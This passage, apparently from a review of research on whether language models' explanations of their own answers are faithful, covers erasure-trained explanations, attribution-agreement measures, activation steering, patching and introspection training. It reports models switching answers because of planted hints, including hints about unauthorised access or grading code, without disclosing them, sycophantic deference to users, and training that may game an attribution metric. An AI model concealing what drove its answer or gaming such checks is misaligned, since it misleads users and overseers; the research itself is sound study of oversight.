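At a flip rate of 0.342, about two thirds of the 7B model's targets fail the test that defines success. If the sample of 1,000 is typical, around 33,000 of the 50,000 training examples trained the model to name a word whose redaction leaves the label unchanged.

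For Sentiment140, erasure's flip rate of 0.342 is roughly the highest that one-word redactions could achieve for the original model on those texts. With two classes, if redacting the top-ranked word doesn't change the label, redacting any other single word won't either. Compared with this maximum, the results after training look much better. Suppose that about 34% of the test texts also had a word that could flip the label, both before and after training. Then the untrained 7B model found such a word in about 35% of the texts that had one (0.120 out of 0.342), and the trained model in about 88% (0.300 out of 0.342). For the 13B model, the same calculation gives a rise from 46% to 84%. These figures are rough because training may have changed how many texts have such a word.

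The other two thirds of the texts may be difficult for different reasons. Some probably contain several words that each support the label, like the toy review or Zhou and Shah's example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful".

Others may resist because Doi and colleagues required the model to answer "positive" or "negative" on Sentiment140. The sensible answer for "I [REDACTED] waking up early" is "unknown", but a model that has to choose may well choose "negative" again. The explanation "hate" then fails, although the redaction removed the only clear evidence. In the 2024 test by Madsen and colleagues, the model could also answer "neutral" or "unknown", and an explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the text without the important words.

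The toy classifier has this problem in an extreme form. It labels a review "positive" unless it finds "dull" or "boring", so no redaction can change the label of a positive review. If a language model also tends to predict one class when evidence is missing, explanations for that class will mostly fail, while explanations for the other will pass more easily. Separate flip rates for positive and negative texts would show this, but Doi and colleagues give only the combined rate. The risk may be greater for AGNews, since one word is about a seventh of an average headline but only a thirteenth of an average Sentiment140 text.

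A target word can be informative even when redacting it doesn't change the label. For example, redacting "hate" might lower the probability of "negative" from 0.99 to 0.60. But the target contains the word but not its score, so the training data don't distinguish this case from one in which redaction barely changes the probability. The model learns to name a word with the same assurance in both cases.

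The flip rate also combines errors that a user would want to distinguish. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models correctly report which pieces of supplied information influenced their answers. It counts omissions, where the model leaves out something that influenced it, separately from false attributions, where the model cites something that didn't. The model can also answer "none". Under the flip rate, a one-word explanation passes if erasing that word flips the label, even if erasing another word would also have flipped it. If no single word would flip the label when erased, the honest answer is that no single word decided it, but the one-word format doesn't allow that answer.

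### Whether the training carries over

Erasure takes only 14 model calls for a 13-word tweet, so anyone who can run the model hardly needs its prediction of the result. Training is more valuable if it also improves explanations that are harder to compute. Madsen and colleagues suggested training a model on one style of explanation and testing it on others to see whether its general ability to explain itself had improved. Doi and colleagues tried this, along with new tasks and longer explanations.

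When the 13B model learned the attribution style on Sentiment140, its flip rate also rose by 0.072 on SNLI and 0.044 on AGNews, two tasks for which it had seen no explanations. These gains are smaller than the 0.115 on Sentiment140 itself. In the redaction and counterfactual styles, training on one task helped little on others.

Doi and colleagues also tested longer explanations on Sentiment140, with no limit on the number of words the models could name. In the attribution style, the flip rate rose from 0.216 to 0.451 for the 7B model and from 0.234 to 0.435 for the 13B model. Naming more words makes a flip easier, so they also compared explanations of equal length, from one word to five. The trained models were consistently better only in the attribution style. This suggests that they learned more than which word ranks first, even though every training target was a single word.

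The results across styles are the most interesting because counterfactuals don't contain [REDACTED]. Doi and colleagues report that the 13B model trained to name words on Sentiment140 also got better at editing a text to change its label. This comparison is fairly solid, with 1,072 valid edits before training and 1,069 after. It is also the best evidence that the model learned something about how words influence the label that isn't specific to the redaction string, although both tests still involve a one-word change that flips the label.

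The evidence for transfer to the redaction style is much weaker. The same training reduced the number of valid redactions from 1,291 to 175 on Sentiment140 and from 2,743 to 1 on AGNews. A model trained to answer with a single word presumably tends to keep doing so when asked for a whole sentence. Doi and colleagues mark results based on fewer than 50 answers, but the exclusion rule keeps this loss out of the flip rate.

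### Whether the models learned a fixed heuristic

Doi and colleagues consider the possibility that the models merely learned a trick that suits the test. They looked at the words that appeared most often in successful explanations from the 13B model trained to name words on Sentiment140:

- For Sentiment140 in the attribution style, the list includes "not", "no", "don't", "can't", "hate", "love" and "sad".
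- For AGNews in the same style, which was a new task for this model, it includes "Iraq", "Putin", "Google", "Microsoft" and "stocks".
- For Sentiment140 counterfactuals, a new style, the most common edit was a deletion. The words that the model inserted include "happy", "hate" and "terrible", but no negations.

They argue that a model with a fixed heuristic would not adapt its vocabulary to the task and style like this, and they cautiously conclude that their trained model may have learned a more general ability to give faithful explanations.

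The lists rule out a memorised set of words, but not a more flexible rule, such as naming the word most typical of the label. That rule would also produce emotional words for sentiment and place names for world news, and the model could follow it without any knowledge of its own behaviour. The lists include only explanations that passed the test, which favours words with a strong influence on the label.

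The untrained model's flip rate was only 0.140, even though it must already have known that "hate" is a negative word. This counts in the researchers' favour because it shows that training added something, but the model could still have learned a fairly simple rule. Four of the ten most common words in the attribution list for Sentiment140 are negations, and removing a negation often reverses the meaning of a sentence. A model that learned to name a negation whenever there is one, and otherwise the most emotional word, might do quite well on tweets.

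One could distinguish such a rule from self-knowledge by using texts for which erasure picks different words for the 7B and 13B models. A rule about language would lead both trained models to name the same word. If each model instead named the word that erasure picks for it, that would be much better evidence that it had learned about its own behaviour.

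## Comparing what drives an answer with what drives its explanation

When asked why it chose an answer, a language model usually writes a sentence or a paragraph, which researchers can't check against an attribution as directly as a single word like "hate". One solution is to compute two attributions, one scoring how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and the other how much it contributed to the explanation. If the two sets of scores are very different, the model presumably relied on different parts of the question to answer and to explain.

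### One attribution for the answer and one for the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, built a measure called CC-SHAP on this idea. It has four steps:

1. It estimates the Shapley value φ of each input token for the model's answer.
2. It divides each value by the sum of the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that only the proportions matter.
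3. It does the same for each token of the explanation in turn and averages the results.
4. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the proportions are identical, near 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose a model labels "I hate waking up early" as negative, and the shares of "hate", "early" and "waking" in that answer are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If their shares in the explanation are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the similarity is 0.95. If the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the explanation depends mostly on "waking", and the similarity falls to 0.33. It stays above 0 because every word contributes positively to both outputs.

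Parcalabescu and Frank applied CC-SHAP to 11 models and five tasks. For explanations written after the answer, the average scores on three of the tasks ranged from −0.19 to 0.25, so the two lists had little in common. Models tuned for chat usually scored higher than their base models.

Estimation error may account for some of the low scores. The method samples 2p + 1 masks for p tokens, so with 50 tokens it samples 101 of about 10¹⁵ possible masks. Noise in either list tends to pull the similarity towards 0. Even with so few masks, each example took about four minutes, so the comparison used only 100 examples per task.

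### Whether agreement is necessary or sufficient

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests of explanations don't measure faithfulness. A typical test inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. This shows whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other, but the answer and the explanation could still come from separate computations, which might not even share parameters. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say that these tests measure self-consistency. They say the same of CC-SHAP, although they think it comes a step closer to the model's inner workings.

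They also ran the older tests on the same models and data. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some tests examined reasoning written before the answer and others examined explanations written after it, but a gap this large makes it hard to believe the tests all measure the same property.

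In their view, a faithful explanation must draw on the input in similar proportions to the answer, but an explanation that does so may still be unfaithful. The second claim is clearly right, because CC-SHAP doesn't measure what the explanation says. Suppose a model labels the sentence about waking up as negative because of "hate", and then writes, "The word 'hate' made no difference to my answer." It wrote this explanation largely because "hate" was in the input, so both attributions would probably give "hate" the largest share, and their agreement would be high even though the explanation is false.

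The first half seems wrong. The model could instead write, "Deleting 'early' would not change my answer." This may well be true, but the explanation's text depends heavily on "early", which hardly affected the answer, so the two attributions would differ even if the explanation is true. More generally, an explanation of why the rejected answers are wrong has to draw on words that the model may not have needed to choose its answer.

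A related experiment also suggests that disagreement isn't always a fault. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, asked four language models to list the words that justified their labels, and compared these lists with the words that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) ranked highest. On film reviews, the overlap was mostly close to chance, yet masking either list's words lowered the label's probability by a similar amount. This is only modest evidence, because masking LRP's words often had a limited effect and because the experiment compared an attribution with the words a model named, not with a second attribution.

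### Tests with edited models

Even if agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness, it could still be a useful sign of it. Testing this requires explanations that are known to be true or false of a particular model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, obtained such explanations by editing facts the models had learned.

In one example, one model is edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. For the first model, a good measure of faithfulness should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer". Zaman and Srivastava calculated how often each measure did this, with random guessing scoring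 0.5.

They mostly made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt, and supplied the explanations themselves so that each pair would clearly differ. The table compares CC-SHAP, applied to explanations that follow the answer, with Filler Tokens, the measure that did best overall. Filler Tokens puts the explanation before the answer, replaces the explanation with dots, and measures how much the answer's probability changes.

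| Task | CC-SHAP, Qwen 2.5 7B | CC-SHAP, Gemma 2 9B | Filler Tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B | Filler Tokens, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.828 | 0.893 |
| Completing analogies | 0.345 | 0.898 | 0.561 | 0.810 |
| Counting objects | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.630 | 0.843 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 0.438 | 0.658 | 0.682 | 0.585 |

CC-SHAP's best and worst results both come from the analogies, where the edits were unreliable. On that task, the edited models assigned the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one in fewer than half of the pairs, which suggests that many of them had not learned the new facts. Without the analogies, CC-SHAP averages 0.53, barely better than guessing. In a ranking based on pairwise comparisons between all the measures, CC-SHAP scored 5 and Filler Tokens scored 29.

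CC-SHAP may have failed because the explanations in each pair differ in a fact about Rihanna but depend to the same degree on the same words of the question, such as "Rihanna" and "singer". The test is therefore somewhat harsh on CC-SHAP, but a user would still want to know which explanation was true.

### Training on the best and worst of five explanations

Admoni and colleagues trained models by comparing attributions, using LIME and layer integrated gradients instead of Shapley values. Their dataset contains 428,000 explanations of 85,000 decisions that two Llama models, with 8 and 3 billion parameters, made on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The model wrote five explanations after each answer, and the researchers computed a separate attribution for each explanation.

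They scored the explanations by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the m tokens in the two attributions:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a token's two ranks. In the example about waking up, the explanation with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a correlation of 1, because the order is the same as for the answer. The explanation with the order reversed gets −1.

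They preferred Spearman correlation to cosine similarity because it separated the five explanations more clearly. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, with attributions from LIME, the larger model's worst explanation had an average correlation of 5.07 and its best 31.76, while the cosine similarities were 7.70 and 8.67. (These scores and the ones below are multiplied by 100.) The correlation was nearly the same for right and wrong answers.

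They trained the model on the best and worst explanation of each answer using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one. For comparison, they used supervised fine-tuning to train another copy to imitate the best explanations. The table shows the larger model's results on ECQA with LIME. In the middle column, the original model gives the answers and the trained model only explains them.

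| Score on ECQA | Original model | Original answers, trained explanations | Trained model for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, mean Spearman | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 |
| Preference training, worst of five | 5.00 | 7.20 | 7.86 |
| Preference training, best of five | 31.30 | 32.86 | 33.45 |
| Preference training, mean cosine | 8.05 | 8.10 | 9.72 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, mean Spearman | 18.22 | 11.42 | 10.68 |

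Preference training raised the mean correlation by 13%, or 2.4 points on a scale with a maximum of 100. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5% in these experiments, and three annotators found the explanations about as plausible as before. Training on one set of questions also raised the correlation on others. For example, training on easy science questions raised the larger model's mean from 19.46 to 21.71 on CODAH, another set of common-sense questions.

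The gain is still small compared with the variation among explanations of the same answer. Sampling five explanations from the original model and keeping the one with the highest score would give an average of 31.30 without any training, though this takes six attributions per question.

For the smaller model, most of the gain came from a change in how it answered. Its mean correlation on ECQA rose from 22.52 to 24.71 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 22.65 when the original model gave the answers. Training seems to have made the two attributions more similar partly by changing what the answers depended on, which doesn't help someone who wants to understand the original model. On a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the training had almost no effect. The worst score rose from 10.83 to 10.87, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24.

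Supervised fine-tuning lowered the mean correlation by 41%. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model needs to be trained on the rejected explanations too. They may be right, but the size of the fall is still surprising, because the model was fine-tuned on explanations that had scored far above average. The fall suggests that the score also depends on properties of the text that have little to do with the model's reasons, such as length or phrasing.

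### Better explanations or better LIME scores

A model trained against LIME might learn to write explanations that score well under LIME without becoming more faithful. Scoring the trained model with a different attribution method can test for this. When Admoni and colleagues did so, the gains largely disappeared. After training with integrated gradients on ECQA, the larger model's mean correlation under LIME on the same questions went from 17.68 to 17.73. They take this to mean that each method captures a different notion of importance, so researchers should choose the one that suits their purpose.

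LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same five explanations for each of 10,880 ECQA questions. They chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings would produce about the same figures. Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, but on these figures, knowing which explanation LIME ranks first doesn't help predict which one integrated gradients ranks first.

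Noise could be one reason. When two rankings of 60 tokens are unrelated, the standard deviation of their correlation is about 13 points on this scale, so the best and worst of five such rankings would typically be about 30 points apart. The actual gap on ECQA was 27, which doesn't by itself show that the preferred explanations were better than the rejected ones. Running LIME twice on the same explanations would show how stable its preferences are. The preferences probably contain some signal, since training on them raised the score on new questions.

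Admoni and colleagues trained only on rank correlation, but cosine similarity also improved, by up to 92.8%. In response to the worry about gaming, they argue that exploiting the noise of one method would have made the other measure worse. This argument is weak because both measures compare the same two attributions. If a certain style of writing makes LIME's list for the explanation resemble its list for the answer, both rank correlation and cosine similarity will rise, whether or not either list is accurate.

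The 92.8% improvement is also small in absolute terms, since the smaller model's score rose from about 1.1 to 2.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. For the larger model, the mean cosine similarity hardly changed when the original model gave the answers. Testing on other attribution methods was a more independent check, and the improvement did not carry over to them.

### Steering an explanation with an attribution

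An attribution can also influence an explanation while the model is writing it. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, do this without any training. They use a version of LRP to score how much each token of the question contributed to the answer. When the model then writes its explanation, they add these scores to its attention weights in three middle layers:

new attention to a token = old attention + α × the token's relevance

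The number α sets the strength of the intervention. If it is too large, the model starts repeating itself, so the value used is just below that point (0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B). The main extra computation is one backward pass per question.

Their test of faithfulness uses hints instead of attributions. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question in a new conversation with a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Another language model judged whether the explanation relied on the hint, and it agreed with human judges about 93% of the time.

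In one example, the task is to estimate 153 + 44. According to the hint, the model has gained unauthorised access to the system and the answer is D, "700 and 899". In its ordinary explanation, the model correctly calculated the sum as 197, then wrote that 197 lies between 700 and 899. With the intervention, it wrote that it had got the answer through the system.

The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations that acknowledged the hint, out of 1,000 switched answers for each type of hint. The direct request was for the true reason, with any hint from outside the question listed separately.

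| Type of hint | Ordinary request | Ordinary request, steered | Direct request | Direct request, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| A professor's opinion | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Answer in grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

Steering helped in every row, but asking more directly helped more for three of the four hints. The attribution method also mattered. In a smaller test with 100 examples per hint and the ordinary request, LRP raised the rate for the professor's opinion from 34% to 49%, and attention rollout to 45%. For grading code, LRP raised it from 3% to 10%, and attention rollout to 4%.

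This is better evidence than a rise in agreement between two attributions, because the experimenters know what changed the answer. However, the benchmark includes only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a method that made the model mention every hint, including those it had ignored, would score just as well. Steering should not make the model mention ignored hints if LRP gives them low relevance, and one could test this by steering the model on questions where the hint did not change the answer.

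### Comparing components inside the model

Two attributions over the words of a question can match even if the model processes those words differently when it answers and when it explains its answer. Some researchers therefore compare parts of the network instead.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, replace SHAP with activation patching. They run the model on a question and on a version with a few words changed so that the correct answer is different. They copy the internal values for one word at one layer from the original run into the altered run, and measure how far this restores the original output. They repeat this for every layer and for every word from the first altered one onwards, which produces one grid of measurements for the answer and another for the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of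 the two grids.

They also object that SHAP's masked inputs are off-distribution. In a task about nonsensical statements, they swapped a few words to make each statement sensible. For the sensible versions, SHAP gave the swapped words a higher average score than the other words in only 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for patching. This comparison favours patching, though, because patching measures the effect of the difference between two runs whose inputs differ only in the swapped words.

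The two measures can also lead to quite different conclusions about the same models. On common-sense questions, the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2 had a CC-SHAP score of 89 out of 100, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 15. Their patching scores were 39 and 37. Without an independent test of these explanations, nobody can tell which result is more accurate.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had five random preference weights for attributes like noise and price, and the training data never stated these weights. In a separate conversation, the model had to report them. The researchers then compared the reported weights with those implied by the model's choices. They call a model faithful if the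 two sets of weights correlate.

The model learned to choose well before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never rewarded accurate reports.

To compare accurate and inaccurate reporters, Atkinson and colleagues froze the model at each of these two stages and trained a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on top of it for each new character. This gave 32 pairs of models that all chose well. In each pair, the model built on the later stage reported its preferences accurately and the other did not.

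They used a form of integrated gradients to score every component of the adapter, once for making choices and once for reporting preferences. The path ran from the adapter switched off to the adapter fully on, so the baseline has a clear meaning as the model before it had learned about this character. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In the faithful models, layer 38 was the most important for both tasks. The unfaithful models also relied most on layer 38 for reports, but on layer 49 for choices.

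They checked these attributions by intervening on the models. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover the same share of the effect. This is good evidence that the faithful models used more of the same components for choosing and reporting, and it doesn't depend only on the similarity scores.

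In the main comparison, every faithful model was built on the later stage of training and every unfaithful one on the earlier stage, so the similarity may partly reflect some other difference between the stages. The method also separates groups better than individual models. The faithful models' similarities had a standard deviation of 0.26, and the unfaithful average of 0.08 was only one standard deviation below the faithful average.

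Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its preferences accurately but through a different mechanism from the one that makes its choices. If such models exist, agreement between components isn't necessary for an accurate report either. They would still be less trustworthy than models that use the same mechanism for both, because further training could change their choices without changing their reports.

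## Training on observed changes in behaviour instead of attribution scores

Researchers can also train a model on questions whose answers they can find directly by experiment. They remove a named part of the input, as in erasure, and record the model's new output. The model then learns to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?"

Doi and colleagues also removed words to make their training targets, but each target identified one word as the most important. A behavioural label records only how the prediction changes when words are removed. In the toy film review, the correct labels are that removing "dull" or "boring" alone changes nothing and that removing both changes the prediction. These labels don't require a rule for dividing the rise of 0.7 between the two words.

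As with attribution methods, someone still has to choose which part of the input to ask about and define what removing it means. A model asked only about "dull" can truthfully answer that removing it would change nothing, and the user may never learn that "boring" was a backup. Removal is easy to define for a hint at the end of an exam question, because the question without the hint is an ordinary exam question, but it is as hard as before to define for a word in the middle of a sentence.

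### Predicting the effects of removals and patches

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and added a line such as "Hint: B" with a randomly chosen letter. They ran the language model Qwen3-8B with and without the hint, then trained a copy of it to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of about the same size from another company, to make the same predictions about Qwen, using the same labels.

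The researchers did the same for activation patching. For example, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" while they overwrite its internal values at one word with values from "Rome is the capital of". The label records whether the completion changes, and to what. It therefore describes the effect of a change inside the network, which scores for input words can't do. But patching has a problem similar to the removal problem. The researchers averaged the values from a block of neighbouring layers and inserted the average into every layer of the block, so the network may have received values unlike any it normally computes.

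The table shows how often each model got the whole prediction about Qwen3-8B right.

| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training matters. Untrained Qwen predicted that only 8.6% of the hints would change the answer, when about half did. Each model was better than the other at explaining itself. When Llama was the model being explained, Llama correctly predicted 48.6% of patching outcomes and Qwen 41.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computation, meaning that it can use information about itself that another model can't.

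Some of their other results complicate this. When they hid the patched-in values from Qwen, it still predicted 59.9% of the outcomes correctly, so it must have got most of them from the sentence and what it had learned about how Qwen tends to complete such sentences. In a separate task of describing what activates a feature inside Llama-3.1-8B, the similar model Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 and Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 76.2. Similar internal values may therefore be enough to give a model the advantage.

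The copy that gives the explanations is also no longer quite the model it explains, because Li and colleagues changed the copy's weights and kept the original fixed. They acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

### Whose behaviour the explanations describe

Training can make old labels out of date, as it may have done for many of Doi and colleagues' news headlines. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a model trained on such labels describes its old behaviour or its new behaviour. They computed all the labels once, from the original Qwen3-8B, and trained the model to minimise

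loss = −log p(label) + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

averaged over the training examples. The first term rewards the model for giving the explanation in the label. The second is a behavioural regulariser. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its ordinary answers have moved from the original ones, and λ, which was 1 in the main experiments, sets how strongly training penalises that movement.

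They trained a separate model for each of three tasks. The first was the MMLU task with hints. In the second, the model judged whether people who described a conflict on Reddit had behaved badly, and the removable part was an instruction that framed the story. In the third, the model refused or complied with a request, and the removable part was a statement of the user's identity, for example that they were a sex-education teacher.

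The regulariser reduced the drift in behaviour but didn't eliminate it, so the old labels were wrong about the trained model on some test questions. On those questions, the explanations matched the model's current behaviour rather than the old labels 79% of the time for hints, 82% for the Reddit stories and 63% for refusals. This is surprising because no training label came from the current behaviour. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling.

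The drifted model matched its own behaviour about 88% of the time, but matched the original labels only 78.5% of the time. The new behaviour was no easier to learn than the original, so that does not explain the difference. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the drifted model's labels, it also matched them 78.5% of the time.

Without the regulariser, the effect reversed and the explanations fitted the original model better. The model's behaviour also drifted much further. Late in training, it gave the original answers both with and without the hint for about 54% of questions, compared with 86% for the regularised model.

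Guo and colleagues then used patching to test whether a model's answer and explanation depended on the same internal values. They paired exam questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to only one of the two. They copied internal values from the model's run on one question into its run on the other, one layer and token at a time, and measured how far each copy shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. Across all these positions, the two shifts correlated at 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.527 in the unregularised one and 0.20 in the original.

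This is good evidence that the regularised model's reports draw on some of the same internal values as its answers. But it is incomplete because an explanation also has to give the answer the model would choose without the hint. When the researchers measured shifts in that answer instead, they found a correlation only when they copied in one direction, and they can't yet say why.

The coupling extended to behaviour that the model learned from other data. In one experiment, the researchers also taught it answers to nonsense science questions, such as which label belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen", without explanations of those answers. For 90.5% of these questions, it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint. A model that had the same explanation training but had not been trained on the nonsense questions predicted these effects only at chance level. Explanations also continued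 to match the model's behaviour when the additional data consisted of warm, empathetic replies, which make a model more inclined to agree with users.

### How wrong the labels can be

Guo and colleagues also added errors on purpose. At every training step, they generated new labels from the model's current behaviour, kept a fixed share of them correct and replaced the rest with randomly chosen wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the explanations still matched the model's current behaviour better than the original model's. When 60% or fewer were correct, the explanations' accuracy collapsed on both.

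The threshold probably isn't a general constant. The researchers used a learning rate five times higher than in their main experiments, because the wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. Another experiment conflicted with their view that coupling depends on agreement between the labels and current behaviour. At very high learning rates, the model drifted far from its labels, yet its preference for describing itself grew. The effect was also absent when they trained only a small set of added weights. They say their account of when coupling emerges is incomplete.

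The errors in this experiment were random, and a model can't learn a rule that predicts random errors, so the correct labels were the only consistent pattern in the data. An attribution method tends to make the same mistake in the same kind of case, and a model could learn those mistakes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an attribution method that is right about 70% of the time is a good source of labels.

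Suppose erasure supplies targets for 1,000 film reviews and is wrong only about the 100 that contain redundant words like "dull" and "boring". The targets are 90% accurate overall, but the model can learn the mistake as easily as everything else because the redundancy is visible in the text.

In an experiment closer to this situation, Guo and colleagues replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with labels that described Llama-3.1-8B, while still regularising Qwen towards its original behaviour. The two sets of labels agreed on only 53% of examples, and the mismatches were systematic because Llama's behaviour has consistent patterns. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's, although the share that matched Qwen's behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

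So systematic errors don't necessarily prevent a model from learning to report on itself, but they can make its reports considerably less accurate. Labels from an attribution method might do more harm, because a LIME coefficient or a Shapley value doesn't measure what happens when someone removes the hint. Llama's labels at least described that effect, in a model that often behaves like Qwen. One could test this by training a model on labels derived from attribution scores and checking its predictions against real removals, especially where features are redundant.

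### Rewarding explanations that mention real influences

The models described so far fill in a fixed sentence about a part that someone else has named. Cheah and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to improve explanations in the model's own words. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and adding "secretly" might change its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit". An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise.

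For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers then measured faithfulness as the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Half the insertions in their data were influential. A model that always or never mentions the insertion gets a correlation of 0.

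For inserted words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B. If the explanations mention the word about half the time, they were right in roughly 77% and 70% of cases. For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the reported scores are higher, at 0.664 and 0.607. But the paper gives the same two figures for models that learned only to answer yes or no on whether an insertion had an influence, so one pair may be a mistake.

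Results from the yes-or-no models also showed that detecting an influence and disclosing it are different skills. The models predicted the influence of inserted words well, with correlations of 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen, but when asked for an explanation, they often gave a generic one that omitted the inserted word.

Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was weak. Llama reached 0.178 on hints after training on inserted words, but training on hints didn't help it with words. Qwen showed no comparable transfer. Explanations also became shorter, particularly when they didn't mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues suggest that the model was avoiding the risk of a wrong mention, but shorter explanations may also leave out context that a reader needs. Because the reward depended on finding a form of the inserted word, an explanation stating that "secretly" made no difference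 would presumably count as a mention.

Cheah and colleagues argue that such labels can't be computed once and reused, but they reused influence labels computed from the model before training. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards these old labels. The results on introspective coupling suggest that old labels can still work if the model's behaviour stays close to the original, but Cheah and colleagues had no regulariser designed to keep it close and didn't measure the drift.

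### The problem of one known hint

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) criticises this line of research for relying on planted hints. The researchers know the possible cause in advance, and there is only one outcome to explain. A model might do well by learning that hints matter on questions it finds hard but not on easy ones. That is real knowledge about its behaviour, but it wouldn't help explain why the model wrote insecure code or misread a request.

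In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning from which a second model, the simulator, could predict their answer to a changed question. In a narrow setting, the original question contained a cue such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the changed question left it out. In a broader setting, a language model changed the question to a related one, for instance by asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least".

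Training raised the score by about 35 points in the narrow setting and by about 2 in the broader one. With cues on one dataset, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. After training, the model's reasoning could openly admit the user's influence. In one case the model first argued that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the user's answer.

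The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The 35 points are on a measure combining the shares of influenced and uninfluenced answers that the simulator classifies correctly, whereas the 2 points are in plain accuracy, which typically started at around 75%. Even so, the broader result is weak. On two of the four main datasets, the simulator improved equally without seeing the reasoning, so the model's answers had become more predictable, but its explanations had not become more informative. On MMLU, there was no improvement.

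The training method may explain the gap. When the model's reasoning did not reveal a cue's influence, the model rewrote the reasoning to state that influence explicitly, and the rewritten version became a training example. A single type of sentence is enough to explain deference to a professor or a user, but not to describe how a model would answer a related question about another substance.

Even among cues, the score rose much more for those that recommended an answer (from 34 to 72) than for those that argued against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect (from 53 to 57). Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the narrow and broader settings.

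### Looking for causes in ordinary prompts

Karvonen and colleagues tried to build a broader training set by finding causes that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects up to 30 responses to each. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, edits the prompt in several ways to find the cause, and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. Another AI model then judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

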